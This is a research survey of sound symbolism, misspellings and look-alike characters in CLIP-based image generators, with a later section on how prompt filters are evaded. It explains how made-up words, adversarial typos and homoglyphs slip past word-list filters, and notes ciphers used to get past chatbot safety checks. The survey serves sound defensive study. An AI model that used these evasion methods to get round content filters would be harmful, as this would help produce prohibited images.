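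The first two rows are strong evidence that the letters of a meaningless string shift its position in a predictable direction. With random pairs, CLIP gets about three in four right. The lower figures for the other three generators are harder to compare because the researchers made only one image per word for them, and one image is much noisier than an average of 50.

The two larger text-only encoders did about as well as CLIP. A model can therefore learn to associate "kitaki" with "spiky" without training on pictures, presumably because English words for spiky things tend to contain certain letters. In CLIP, pictures may have strengthened the link, but the test doesn't show that they created it.

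The test gave a clearer result in reverse, when Alper and Averbuch-Elor built a direction from the 648 made-up words and used it to sort the twenty adjectives. The AUC was 0.98 for CLIP and 0.97 for Stable Diffusion. With ten adjectives on each side, there are only a hundred pairs to compare, so 0.98 means about two pairs were in the wrong order. They then ranked thousands of real words along the same direction. For Stable Diffusion, the nouns at the round end included "butterball", "yolk" and "turnip", and those at the sharp end included "shard", "kite" and "hexagon". For CLIP, the sharp end included "prefix", "exit" and "task", which don't name sharp things but do contain x, t or k. The direction in CLIP's text encoder seems to reflect partly shape and partly spelling, and generating pictures seems to filter out some of the effect of spelling.

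The classic pair, "kiki" and "bouba", gives less stable results than the averages. In CLIP, "kiki" ranked 52 percentage points above "bouba" on the scale of all 648 words. With other prompts the gap ranged from 67 points to −35, with the negative value coming from the prompt "a kiki item". The AUC over all the words stayed between 0.75 and 0.84. Judging the effect from a single pair of words and a single prompt could easily lead to the wrong conclusion in either direction.

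People matched made-up words to the images Stable Diffusion generated from them somewhat more often than chance. Each participant saw two images and two words, so guessing would succeed half of the time. For images of "kiki" and "bouba", 100 participants matched 73% correctly, and for words drawn from the larger set, 75 participants matched 55% correctly. Just over half of the first group already knew of the kiki-bouba effect, but those who didn't still matched 70% correctly.

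The 55% is the more relevant figure for made-up words in general, and it is small. The difference was also small in an automated count of corners. Images from the sharp words had 12.75 corners on average, 11% more than the 11.47 in images from the round words. With 32,400 images, this difference can't be luck, but a user who typed one such word would seldom notice it.

To check whether the models could have learned the effect from text about the experiment, the researchers searched about two billion LAION captions and found only 12 that mention both "bouba" and "kiki". Prompts such as "the bouba-kiki effect" also failed to produce the well-known shapes.

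Some of the invented words look like English ones, and this influence is harder to exclude. Stable Diffusion drew something like a doughnut for "donudo". The researchers removed such words by hand for the matching test with people, but they kept all 648 invented words when calculating the AUC.

### What the test leaves open about tokens

The score compares an input string with an output embedding or picture, so it cannot separate the tokeniser's contribution from that of the later layers. Alper and Averbuch-Elor describe their method as agnostic on this point. They also leave open whether the models link letters to shapes directly or have learned something about the sounds the letters stand for.

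The two sets of words share no letter except a, so they can share hardly any tokens. "Kitaki" might reach the encoder as "ki", "ta" and "ki·", and "bodubo" as "bo", "du" and "bo·". If the row for "ki" is slightly associated with sharp things because "ki" appeared in captions as a piece of "spiky" words, adding up rows would be enough to produce the result. One could test this by fitting a fixed contribution to the score for each token and checking how well the sums predict the scores of words left out of the fit. Good predictions would suggest that the rows explain the result, while large errors would mean that the layers respond to combinations of tokens.

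### Testing with drawings

Later studies used methods closer to the experiments on people. In *What does Kiki look like?*, Verhoef, Shahrasbi and Kouwenhoven (2024) tested models on 17 pairs of shapes, each with one jagged and one curved shape. Nine pairs came from earlier experiments on people, and a program drew the other eight by joining random points with straight lines or curves. For each image, the models had to choose a name from 36 syllables, such as "loo" and "kee", to complete the sentence "The label for this image is ...".

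They tested four models: OpenAI's CLIP, ViLT, BLIP2 and the chatbot GPT-4o. When they looked only at the best-scoring syllable for each shape, CLIP and GPT-4o chose the expected consonants and vowels more often than not, and the difference was statistically significant. For CLIP, the difference disappeared when they analysed the probabilities of all 36 syllables. With two-syllable names, CLIP still showed a small effect in its top choices, but GPT-4o's answers mostly didn't depend on the shape. It answered "nohmoh" in 25 of 33 trials, 12 times for jagged shapes and 13 times for curved ones. ViLT and BLIP2 never showed the effect.

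*Cross-modal Associations in Vision and Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, Shahrasbi and Verhoef, 2025) followed up by testing two versions of CLIP, one with each type of image encoder. The tests used ten prompts and four sets of labels, including words built by the 2023 recipe. A pair of shapes counted as correct only if CLIP chose a round label for the curved shape and a sharp label for the jagged one. CLIP was correct about 80% of the time on real English adjectives such as "spiky" and "curved", but performed at about chance on every set of made-up words.

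A second experiment tested which parts of an image produce the match. The researchers put both shapes side by side in one image and used Grad-CAM to estimate how much each region contributed to the cosine between the image and a label. If CLIP linked "kiki" with jagged things, the jagged half should contribute more to the score for "kiki". For "bouba" and "kiki", and for "maluma" and "takete", neither version of CLIP reliably beat chance, which is 25% because both labels must be right. One version favoured the round shape for nearly any label. The regions that mattered were mostly the centres of the shapes or empty background, and seldom the edges.

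Loakman, Li and Lin (2024), in *With Ears to See and Eyes to Hear*, found much the same in chatbots that accept pictures. GPT-4, Gemini and three sizes of the open model LLaVA chose names for 50 generated images of spiky or rounded things. Only a few combinations of model and word pair matched the majority choice of ten people more often than chance. LLaVA tended to pick whichever name came first in the question. GPT-4 did much better on a related task about size, agreeing with people more than 90% of the time that "zil" suits a tiny thing and "zal" a huge one. So the models may have learned some links between letters and meaning more firmly than the one between letters and shape.

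### Why the results disagree

The 2023 test of CLIP used no images. Both the made-up words and the adjectives went through the text encoder, so an AUC of 0.77 means that words like "kitaki" tend to lie nearer to the word "spiky" than words like "bodubo" do. The later tests measured whether "kitaki" lies nearer to a drawing of something spiky. Verhoef and colleagues suggest that the earlier result may come from regularities within language, which the results for text-only encoders in the table would support. That explains the Stable Diffusion result less well, because the researchers measured the pictures it generated.

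The scoring rules also differ in what they can detect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that CLIP gives these cosines:

| Label | Round shape | Jagged shape |
|---|---|---|
| bouba | 0.260 | 0.255 |
| kiki | 0.240 | 0.245 |

Each label gets a higher probability for the expected shape than for the other, "bouba" for the round one and "kiki" for the jagged one. But at CLIP's logit scale of 100, "bouba" gets 88% of the probability for the round shape and 73% for the jagged one, so it is the top label for both and the pair counts as a failure. A test that picks one label per image mostly measures which label scores higher overall, while the AUC detects a small average shift over hundreds of words.

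Something like this did happen. Verhoef and colleagues found an oddly high probability for "bouba" with both shapes, and Kouwenhoven and colleagues report that CLIP mostly chose the same few labels whatever the image. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the 2024 analysis of all the probabilities should have caught a clear shift and found none for CLIP. With only 17 pairs of shapes, it could have missed a small one.

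The studies used different CLIP models too. Alper and Averbuch-Elor tested a large OpenCLIP model whose text encoder alone has 340 million parameters, while OpenAI's model in the 2024 study has 151 million for both encoders together. Bare outlines also differ from the photographs that make up most of CLIP's training data, although its 80% score on real adjectives shows that it can read the drawings fairly well.

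The later studies are the better test of whether CLIP perceives shapes and sounds as people do, and the answer is mostly no. But a made-up word needs to shift the text encoder's output only slightly to affect a generated image. The 2023 measurements still hold on that narrower point, and the later work doesn't contradict them. Kouwenhoven and colleagues themselves accept that the models encode relations between the forms of words and the ideas of roundness and jaggedness.

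### Japanese models

If the link comes from the vocabulary of a language, it should change with the language. Iida and Funakura (2024), in *Investigating Iconicity in Vision-and-Language Models*, repeated the 2023 test with Japanese versions of CLIP and Stable Diffusion, using Japanese prompts and adjectives. The AUC was 0.43 for CLIP and 0.51 for Stable Diffusion, no better than guessing. A weak bouba-kiki effect among Japanese speakers doesn't explain this result, because according to Kouwenhoven and colleagues, they showed the strongest effect among speakers of 25 languages in an earlier study.

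In both Japanese models, the consonants fell in a different order from the English sets, with p towards the round end and g towards the sharp end instead of the reverse. Japanese has many sound-imitating words that fit this order. "Pocha-pocha" means chubby and "puku-puku" describes puffing up, while "giza-giza" means serrated and "gotsu-gotsu" rugged. Iida and Funakura conclude that the models learned the sound patterns of Japanese, which matches the idea that letters take their associations from the words they occur in. But they explained the order after seeing it, and with only ten consonants and so many imitative words, many orders would have found some support.

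They also point to a weakness in the measurement. The direction *w* is the difference between the sum of the sharp adjectives and the sum of the round ones. The cosine between those two sums is about 0.93 in English and 0.98 in Japanese. For two vectors of length 1 with cosine *c*, the difference has length √(2 − 2*c*), which is 0.37 for the English value and 0.20 for the Japanese one. Because the Japanese difference is much smaller, any noise in the adjectives distorts its direction more.

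The Japanese lists were also unequal, with ten round adjectives and eight sharp ones. Subtracting the sum of the sharp list from the sum of the round list leaves about two adjectives' worth of what all the prompts share. If the adjectives in both lists are about equally alike, this leftover is slightly larger than the part that separates round from sharp. Much of the score would then measure how close a word is to a typical prompt, which has nothing to do with shape. Averaging each list before subtracting would remove the problem.

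Alper and Averbuch-Elor had found the effect in four other languages by prompting the multilingual generator Kandinsky in Finnish, Indonesian, Hungarian and Lithuanian, with AUCs from 0.60 to 0.73. These runs don't test the role of vocabulary as well as the Japanese ones do, because they used the same model and the same 648 strings each time and changed only the sentence around the strings. The strings could have kept associations that Kandinsky learned from English captions. The Japanese models read words in Japanese script, so their tokens had to get their associations from Japanese text.

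## Misspelt words and encoders trained to tolerate them

A made-up word can take on meaning from pieces of real words, so a real word can lose its meaning if one wrong letter changes its pieces. Abad Rocamora and colleagues altered two characters in a caption about a bear, so that it began "A big burly griezly bear", and Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew a footballer. They don't explain the result, but "griezly" begins with the same five letters as the surname of Antoine Griezmann, a French footballer with many captioned photographs on the web.

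### What a wrong letter does to the embedding

A wrong letter can turn a word into another real word, as when "bear" becomes "beer". The generator then draws beer, which is correct for the text it received. More often, the tokenizer splits the misspelt word into fragments, as it did with "herom", and this distorts the embedding of the whole text.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured how far changing a few characters can move CLIP's text embedding. For captions from MS-COCO, a standard collection of photographs with short descriptions, a program searched for the one-character change that moved the embedding furthest. The cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original and altered captions averaged 0.56 after one change, 0.33 after two and 0.13 after four.

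Language models that work with tokens have the same weakness. *Beyond Clean Accuracy* (2026) tests a possible remedy, which is to give the model text as an image.

### Typing errors in prompts

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Text-to-image Diffusion Models against Real-world Attacks*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested Stable Diffusion on three kinds of error: typing slips such as "rde" for "red", look-alike characters such as a zero for an o, and spellings that sound alike, such as "read" for "red". Their program deleted each word of a prompt in turn to find the one whose removal changed the pictures most. It then tried five random errors in that word, kept the most damaging one, and went on to the next word if the pictures had not changed enough.

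On four sets of 100 prompts, typing slips chosen in this way lowered the average CLIP-Score by 0.044 to 0.065, with only two or three characters changed per prompt. Three annotators rated the match between picture and prompt more than one point lower for 77% to 84% of the prompts. The program could also switch letters between upper and lower case, but this can't have contributed because CLIP's tokeniser converts all text to lower case.

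Careless typing does much less harm than typos found by searching for damaging ones. When the researchers altered the most important words by hand, many prompts still gave correct pictures. In their automatic tests on prompts written by ChatGPT, the match between picture and prompt fell more than twice as fast with searched typos as with random ones. *ProTIP* (2024) criticises earlier studies for examining only the worst case and proposes a statistical method for testing a generator against random errors. The worst case matters for deliberate attacks, but it overstates the risk from ordinary typing mistakes.

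Gao and colleagues also examined whether the text encoder alone causes the failures. They ran one search for errors that moved CLIP's embedding of the prompt as far as possible, and another for errors that spoiled the pictures while keeping that embedding close to the original. For typing slips, each point of text similarity lost went with a loss of 0.21 points in the picture's match under the first search and 0.46 under the second. Part of this gap follows from the design, because the second search selected for errors that spoil the picture but change the embedding little. Still, the results show that some misspellings can do this.

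### Look-alike letters from other alphabets

The capital A looks the same in Latin, Greek and Cyrillic, but Unicode, the standard that numbers the characters of the world's scripts, gives each version its own number. In UTF-8 the Greek and Cyrillic letters take two bytes each and share neither with the Latin letter, so CLIP's tokeniser cannot connect them. The tokeniser also lower-cases the text, which turns the Greek capital into α, so it no longer looks the same as the Latin letter.

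Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis*, replaced single letters in prompts for DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion with look-alike characters from other scripts. Replacing a letter in an unimportant word kept the subject of the image but changed its cultural setting or appearance. With a Greek A at the start of "A city in bright sunshine", DALL-E 2 drew cities with Greek architecture, two of which looked like Athens. With a Korean or Arabic character for the o in "A photo of an actress", the faces, clothes and jewellery followed Korean or Arab stereotypes. Replacing a letter in the subject's name left the subject out of the image. With a Cyrillic letter for the B in "Big Ben in the rain", the images showed rainy places without the tower.

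Both effects fit the account of how tokens get their meaning. Greek letters occur mainly in captions of Greek things, so their embedding rows and the layers above can learn that association. When the Latin B in "Ben" is replaced, the word no longer gets its usual token. The character ọ, which appears in Vietnamese and several African languages, pushed DALL-E 2 towards Vietnamese faces and Stable Diffusion towards African ones. The effects weaken in long prompts and when the prompt states a conflicting detail, such as blond hair.

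Struppek and colleagues traced the associations to the text encoder. They subtracted the embedding of the Latin o from that of a foreign letter and added the difference to the embedding of an ordinary English prompt. This produced the same kind of cultural shift without changing the text. They also measured whether letters of a script lie closer than Latin letters to words for the matching culture, such as "Athens" and "Crete" for Greek. In Stable Diffusion's CLIP encoder, the association was 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations for Greek, Cyrillic, Arabic and Korean, and 1.1 for letters used in African languages, all statistically significant.

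In a version of CLIP trained on about a hundred languages, the same measure ranged from −0.46 to 0.40, and none of the values was significant. Struppek and colleagues attribute this to the multilingual training. But the two encoders also differ in design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

They also repaired the original encoder by training a copy of it for 500 steps. The copy learned to give a prompt with a look-alike letter the same embedding that the frozen original gives the prompt in Latin letters. A second loss term kept the embeddings of unaltered prompts where they were. This removed nearly all of the cultural shift for the five characters they trained on and hardly changed image quality (the FID went from 17.05 to 17.22).

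### Training an encoder to ignore small edits

Abad Rocamora and colleagues applied the same idea to any small change in the text. They measured changes by edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one string into another. "Bear" and "beer" are one edit apart. "Doctor" and "doctro" are two apart, because swapping neighbouring letters does not count as a single edit.

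Write *S<sub>i</sub>* for a caption, *S′* for an altered version and *d* for the edit distance between them. Let *f*<sub>0</sub> be the original text encoder, whose weights stay frozen, and *f<sub>θ</sub>* the copy in training. The objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{S':\,d(S_i,S')\le k}\ \lVert f_0(S_i)-f_\theta(S')\rVert^2$$

The inner part of the training finds the altered caption whose embedding is furthest from the original caption's, and the outer part adjusts the new encoder to move that embedding closer to the original's. Because the target is the old encoder's embedding, an image generator built for the old encoder can use the new one without retraining.

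Finding the true maximum would be slow. With an alphabet of 100 characters, a caption of 50 characters has about 10,000 versions at distance one. The method, called LEAF, tries only 100 of them:

1. It puts a space in 50 random places, either between two characters or in place of one, and keeps the place where the space does most damage.
2. It tries 50 random characters in that place and keeps the most damaging one.

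The researchers trained on 80,000 captions, went through them 30 times and allowed one edit per caption.

LEAF accepts an edit to a caption only if the caption then contains fewer English words than before, according to a dictionary. It accepts "griezly" for "grizzly" but rejects "beer" for "bear", because pulling "a grizzly beer" towards the embedding of "a grizzly bear" during training would teach the encoder to confuse beer with bears.

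The results below are for the ViT-L/14 model. Image accuracy is the share of ImageNet photographs that the model labels correctly. News accuracy is the share of news items that it sorts correctly into four topics by comparing each text with one picture per topic. The last column gives the accuracy after a program makes the most harmful one-character change it can find.

| Text encoder | Images | News, unaltered | News, one character changed |
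|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.7% | 78.7% | 44.5% |
| Trained with the English-word rule | 72.6% | 78.0% | 63.2% |
| Trained without the rule | 65.5% | 78.2% | 66.3% |

Training with the rule recovered more than half of the accuracy lost to the altered character, but lowered image accuracy by about two points. Dropping the rule gained three more points on altered news and lost seven on images. With two edits per caption and no rule, image accuracy fell to 53.3%. A likely reason is that learning to treat similar spellings alike also makes it harder for the encoder to keep different things apart. The embeddings of ten ImageNet class names moved closer together as the training edits became stronger.

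All three rows use an image encoder already trained to resist small changes in pixels. With CLIP's ordinary image encoder, training the text encoder raised accuracy on altered news from 44.7% to 60.1% but lowered image accuracy from 76.4% to 73.4%.

An encoder trained to tolerate misspellings is still very vulnerable to them. When the model sorted short film reviews into positive and negative, a one-character edit chosen by search cut the original encoder's accuracy from 71.2% to 6.8%. The trained encoder's accuracy under the same attack was 23.2%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. A short review may have only one or two words that show whether it is positive or negative, so the model has little other evidence to use.

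### Search and image generation with altered captions

For image search, the researchers altered 1,000 MS-COCO queries to move their embeddings towards an unrelated sentence such as "This is an image of a pyramid". The original ViT-L/14 model ranked the right picture first for 49.1% of unaltered queries, 37.3% of queries with one change and 30.7% of those with two. With the robust encoders, the figures were 48.7%, 45.1% and 40.2%. A larger model, ViT-g/14, lost more accuracy on unaltered queries after robust training, falling from 60.6% to 56.0%.

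For image generation, they put the new text encoder into Stable Diffusion 1.5 and searched for edits to the caption that moved its embedding as far as possible. They allowed up to four edits, though training had covered only one.

| Characters changed | Cosine with the original caption: old encoder | Trained encoder | CLIP-Score of the picture: old encoder | Trained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
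| 0 | – | – | 0.315 | 0.310 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.275 | 0.280 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.230 | 0.252 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.195 | 0.226 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.49 | 0.174 | 0.203 |

The trained encoder also tolerates misspellings with more changes than those used in training. In the news test, it was more accurate than the original encoder at every distance up to five changes, and the original's accuracy was close to zero at four or more.

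The pictures improved much less than the embeddings did. With one change, the cosine rose from 0.56 to 0.87, but the CLIP-Score rose only from 0.275 to 0.280. This is probably because the training objective covers only the embedding of the whole text, whereas Stable Diffusion uses the vectors at all 77 positions. The objective does not directly correct the vector at the misspelt word. Gao and colleagues' misspellings support this explanation, since they spoiled pictures while leaving the text embedding close to the original.

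### Words that sound alike

Edit distance treats all letters alike, so "pridge" and "zridge" are equally far from "bridge", though "pridge" sounds much closer to an English speaker. *IPA-CLIP* (Matsuhira, Hirayama and colleagues, 2023) adds a third encoder to CLIP that takes phonetic symbols instead of spelling. It represents each consonant by whether it is voiced, where in the mouth the sound arises and how the speaker makes it. The sounds *p* and *b* differ only in voicing, so their vectors start out close together. The new encoder learned from about 1.17 million English texts to reproduce the embedding that CLIP's own text encoder gives the written version.

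To test it on made-up words, they replaced the first consonant of 216 ImageNet class names to make 3,530 words, such as "zesk" from "desk". For each one, the model had to find the 50 photographs of the original object. When the old and new consonants shared two of the three features, the phonetic encoder found a proportion of the photographs 0.112 higher than CLIP did with the same made-up words in ordinary spelling.

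In a two-dimensional map of the embeddings, the phonetic encoder places "Pridge" and "Britch" next to "Bridge", while CLIP places no made-up word near it. Such maps distort distances, so the retrieval test is better evidence. CLIP's embeddings also partly reflect how words sound. Their similarities had rank correlations of 0.30 to 0.59 with people's ratings of how alike the words sound, compared with 0.39 to 0.64 for the phonetic encoder.

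The phonetic encoder is worse with rare real words. It labelled 59.0% of photographs correctly across 912 classes, compared with 71.2% for CLIP, and it labelled a block plane as a buckle. Averaging the two encoders' embeddings gave 79.9% on the 297 classes with common names, compared with CLIP's 76.5%.

The same group later generated pictures from such embeddings. In their study of blending, Matsuhira and colleagues give the example "calve", an uncommon English verb that sounds like both "calf" and "cave", so a picture of a calf in a cave might suit it. Their encoder gives the string a single embedding, but Stable Diffusion needs a vector for each token, so a further step has to reconstruct those vectors. The group first used a small network for this, then replaced it with a search for the nearest known embeddings followed by linear regression, which improved the pictures.

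### Tolerance and the pull of made-up words

An encoder trained to tolerate misspellings should link some made-up words more strongly to images, because training moves a string that is one letter away from a real word towards that word's embedding. IPA-CLIP provides the nearest evidence, since "zesk" found more desks with an encoder built to take sound into account. But "zesk" is only one letter away from "desk". Millière's "uccoisegeljaros" has 15 letters and the longest of its source words has seven, so it is at least eight edits from any of them, whereas LEAF trains on strings one edit away.

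Training an encoder to tolerate misspellings could make made-up words more or less effective, because the training objective rewards two solutions equally. The encoder can get better at recognising words from fragments, which would help a made-up word built from fragments. It can also rely more on the intact words around the misspelling. A made-up word in a sentence would then count for less, and one on its own would have no surrounding words to help the encoder interpret it.

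The English-word rule uses a dictionary that covers only English, so an edit that turns "hand" into "hund", the German for "dog", would presumably pass. Training would then teach the encoder to associate the German word with hands. Any single edit of this kind is rare, but across 2.4 million altered captions the encoder is repeatedly trained to treat strings outside the English dictionary as misspelt English. This could weaken the foreign associations that macaronic words, which mix languages, depend on.

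None of these studies measured the effect on words like Millière's. The test would be easy to run, because Abad Rocamora and colleagues have published their encoders. One could embed a set of macaronic words with both the old encoder and the new one, and compare how similar each encoder makes them to the words they should evoke, measured by cosine. Random strings of the same length would serve as a control, since the training may shift the embeddings of all unfamiliar strings together.

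## Prompt filters and replacement text encoders

An encoder that tolerates misspellings doesn't address Millière's concern about filters. The simplest prompt filter compares each word of a prompt with a list of forbidden words and refuses the prompt if one matches. The image generator, however, works on vectors that the text encoder computes from the prompt, and a string that isn't on the list can have a vector close to that of a forbidden word.

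A service that banned pictures of birds could block "bird", "heron", "uccelli" and every other bird name in every language, and "uccoisegeljaros" would still pass. Adding that string to the list would achieve little, because there are about 1.7 × 10<sup>21</sup> strings of 15 lower-case letters. Even if only one in a trillion produced birds, more than a billion would work. The service could block fragments of words too, but banning "gel" because "Vögel" (German for "birds") ends that way would also ban "angel".

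### What existing filters let through

*T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested several filters on 6,432 prompts in 14 categories, including violence, drug crime and copyrighted characters. Stable Diffusion 1.4 made two images for each prompt, and a prompt counted as getting through if either image showed the prohibited content.

| Filter | Prompts that got through |
|---|---|
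| None | 79% |
| Word list | 12% |
| Classifier on the prompt's text features | 25% |
| Image classifier for sexual content | 66% |
| Image classifier for other offensive content | 51% |
| All four together | 9% |

The 25% is the average of the paper's 14 category figures. The paper's average column gives 17%, which is also the figure for the last category and may be a copying error.

The word list did best for two reasons that would not hold in general. Zhang and colleagues wrote it for this benchmark, because existing lists missed many of the categories, and they had polished the prompts to make the risky meaning clear. Several research groups have shown that automated searches can find prompts that pass a filter and still produce prohibited pictures. The word list failed in many categories against made-up words found this way, while the text classifier did better than any other filter.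 Zhang and colleagues explain that the made-up words still carry the risky meaning in the feature space, where the classifier operates.

All the prompts in the benchmark are risky, so it can't measure how often a filter refuses harmless ones, and a filter that refused everything would get a perfect score.

### Allowing only dictionary words

The most radical remedy Millière discusses is to refuse any prompt containing a word that is missing from a comprehensive multilingual dictionary. This would block both macaronic and evocative words without having to identify what they depict, but it would not block a prohibited scene described in ordinary words.

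Millière acknowledges that it would also refuse proper names and typing errors, but he doesn't estimate how many prompts that would affect. The service would refuse longer prompts more often. If one word in a hundred is a surname, brand name or typing error, it would refuse about 18% of 20-word prompts (1 − 0.99<sup>20</sup>).

### Flagging short tokens

A milder rule uses the tokeniser as the detector. Unfamiliar text breaks into short tokens, so the average number of characters per token is a rough measure of how ordinary the text is. Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, applied this measure to encoded messages sent to chatbots to get past safety checks. In one example, a 613-character passage takes 128 tokens in plain English (4.8 characters per token) and 294 in a simple letter-shifting cipher (2.1 characters per token).

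One study took about 20,000 English prompts and encoded each in five ways, for example by reversing it. A cut-off on the number of characters per token, set between 2.69 and 2.92 depending on the tokeniser, separated plain from encoded prompts with 99.7% to 99.9% accuracy. The check adds almost no computation, since the model has to tokenise the text anyway.

Made-up words are harder to catch because they are short and often consist of real pieces. "A painting of a cat" has 19 characters and five CLIP tokens, or 3.8 characters per token. Replacing "cat" with "bozuman" gives 23 characters and seven tokens, or 3.3 per token, which is still above all the cut-offs. For partly encoded prompts, Zychlinski and Kainan propose checking a sliding window of a few tokens. Five tokens covering "of a bozuman" average 2.4 characters, which is low enough to flag, but "of a cat on a" also takes about five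 tokens and averages 2.6. These cut-offs come from language models' tokenisers, and CLIP's would need its own, but short words and short fragments would still overlap.

A macaronic word made of long fragments might not stand out. If the tokeniser cut "uccoisegeljaros" into four pieces, they would average 3.75 characters. The rule also penalises rare names and other languages. Zychlinski and Kainan had to add a second tokeniser, GPT-2's, so that the detector could distinguish ordinary Chinese and Arabic from encoded English.

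### Comparing embeddings

A filter can also work on the same kind of data as the generator. Let *f* be a text encoder, *p* the prompt, *C* a list of forbidden concepts and *τ* a threshold. The filter refuses the prompt if

$$\max_{c\in C}\ \cos\big(f(p),f(c)\big)>\tau$$

Spelling affects a filter that compares embeddings only by changing the prompt's embedding. However, harmless concepts can also have embeddings close to forbidden ones. If "bird" were forbidden, a low similarity threshold might block prompts about kites and feathers, while a high one would miss made-up words whose embeddings only roughly match that of "bird". *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) adds that such filters are fragile near the threshold, where a small change in wording can bring a prompt's similarity score below it.

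A classifier trained on embeddings can draw a more complicated boundary than a single threshold. In *InGuard*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built one for five recent image generators. It averages the vectors that the generator's own text encoder produces for the prompt, and a small network grades the average for sexual content, gore and five protected cartoon characters.

Across the five generators, the filter wrongly flagged 3.8% to 6.6% of harmless prompts, compared with 8.0% and 13.1% for two separate language models trained for the same job. It was also slightly more accurate than both in every category and added less than a tenth as many parameters. Some of the harmless test prompts were written to be close to the boundary with harmful ones, such as "a round blue robot animal without ears", which resembles the protected character Doraemon.

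Even a few per cent of false alarms is a lot when most users are harmless. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 prompts are prohibited and that a filter catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would flag 95 prompts correctly and 495 by mistake. *InGuard* therefore refuses only the worst prompts and edits the embeddings of the others it flags. If the columns of a matrix *C* are the embeddings of forbidden concepts, then

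$$P_C=C\,(C^{\top}C)^{-1}C^{\top}$$

projects a vector onto the directions of those concepts, and multiplying by *I* − *P<sub>C</sub>* removes them. The system applies this most strongly to the tokens that seem to contribute most to the forbidden meaning. Depending on the generator, this turned 30% to 68% of unsafe pictures into safe ones and noticeably altered 1% to 8% of harmless ones.

Using the generator's own encoder helps with made-up words, because a separate classifier has its own tokeniser and may cut the word into pieces that have no link to the forbidden subject, so that it passes a prompt the generator will draw. One weakness is that the filter averages the token vectors. A made-up word of three tokens supplies only three of the 40 vectors in a 40-token prompt, although other tokens' vectors may also carry some of its content. The reported rates come from ordinary wording, because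 a vision-language model wrote most of the test prompts from real pictures. Wang and colleagues name robustness to adversarial rewriting as an important next step.

### Checking the picture

An image classifier doesn't use the prompt, so it treats an image the same way whether the user typed "bird" or "uccoisegeljaros". But it can miss content that its developers didn't train it to recognise. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the classifier for sexual content cut the share of explicit prompts that got through from 98% to 17%, but the share for bloody scenes stayed almost unchanged at 67%. The other image classifier cut the share for bloody scenes from 68% to 18%, but 83% of explicit prompts still got through.

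Millière suggests a variant that needs no special classifier. The service would find the words closest to the finished picture in the shared space and compare them with the list of forbidden words. A word list would then work again, because it would be checked against real words whatever the user had typed.

The main drawback of checking finished pictures is wasted computing time, since the generator has to finish a picture before the service can reject it. *InGuard* instead predicts the final picture from a half-finished one and classifies the prediction. Its F1 scores, which account for both missed cases and false alarms, were 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points lower than those for finished pictures. When it stopped a request, it saved at least half of the generator's steps.

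Checking both the prompt and the picture works well on ordinary prompts. Without any filter, 44% to 57% of requests in the test set ended safely, depending on the generator. With a separate text classifier and a check on the finished picture, 97% to 99% did, but the filters blocked 9% to 11% of harmless requests. *InGuard* was about as safe and blocked or altered 3% to 5% of harmless requests.

### Removing the subject from the model

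Developers can also leave prohibited pictures out of the training data. A generator that has never learned to draw something shouldn't produce it from either a real word or a made-up one. Millière doubts that this is enough, because a good model can combine harmless things it has learned into a harmful scene. In work by Rassin and colleagues, DALL-E 2 showed a similar ability to draw a subject indirectly when it produced cranes from a description that didn't include the word.

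Changing the model after training has similar limits. Zhang and colleagues compared nine ways to suppress unwanted subjects in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The method that suppressed the most across nearly all categories also did the most damage to ordinary pictures, lowering their CLIP-Score from 0.31 to 0.25 in the test on violent, sexual and similar content. Suppression also tends to cover one subject at a time. The generator PixArt, which Zhang and colleagues suspect has suppression built into its weights, produced explicit pictures for only 21% of the relevant prompts but pictures of weapons and conflict for 93%.

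### The encoders that replaced CLIP's

If the weakness came from CLIP's tokeniser and training, a different text encoder might remove it. Most recent open generators have made that change already, and the seven below do without CLIP altogether:

| Generator | Text encoder |
|---|---|
| SANA | Gemma |
| Lumina-Image 2.0 | Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters |
| Z-Image-Turbo | Qwen3, 4 billion |
| FLUX.2 klein, 9B version | Qwen3, 8 billion |
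| Qwen-Image-2512 | Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion, and ByT5 |
| InternVL-U | InternVL3.5 |

The Gemma entries come from *Follow the Flow* and *oboro* (2025), and the rest from the *InGuard* tests. Qwen is Alibaba's family of language models, and "VL" marks versions that also accept pictures. ByT5 is a relative of T5 that reads single bytes and has no merge list. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), another open generator, uses the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL.

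CLIP's vocabulary has 49,408 entries, Qwen3's has 151,669 and Gemma 3's has about 262,000. The T5 version that Chandrasegaran, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined in *Text-to-Image Generative Modeling Without Language Pretraining* has 32,100. SigLIP 2, a newer CLIP-type model from Google, also uses a Gemma tokeniser.

A larger vocabulary has room for more whole words, including foreign ones. If "uccelli" and "oiseaux" have their own tokens, captions with them no longer train the embeddings of their fragments, which could weaken macaronic words. But the size of the vocabulary matters less than the text used to learn its merges. Chandrasegaran and colleagues trained a tokeniser with only 16,384 entries, mainly for image captions. On new captions, it averaged 4.77 bytes per token, about the same as Qwen3's tokeniser, which averaged 4.76 with nine times as many entries. T5's averaged 4.15. Whatever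 the size of its vocabulary, a tokeniser must still cut a newly invented word into pieces.

*Demystifying Flux Architecture* (2025) notes that T5 learned from text alone, so its training never pulled its vectors towards images. T5's embedding for a word fragment reflects the sentences the fragment appeared in, and the image generator separately learns what to draw for the vectors T5 outputs. A made-up word has to work through both steps to produce the intended image.

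Qwen3 was also trained on far more text than a model that learned from captions. Its roughly 36 trillion training tokens include many more rare words and languages, which could make it better at working out the parts of an invented word. Zychlinski and Kainan point out that language models can often interpret text in ciphers that the filters in front of them don't recognise.

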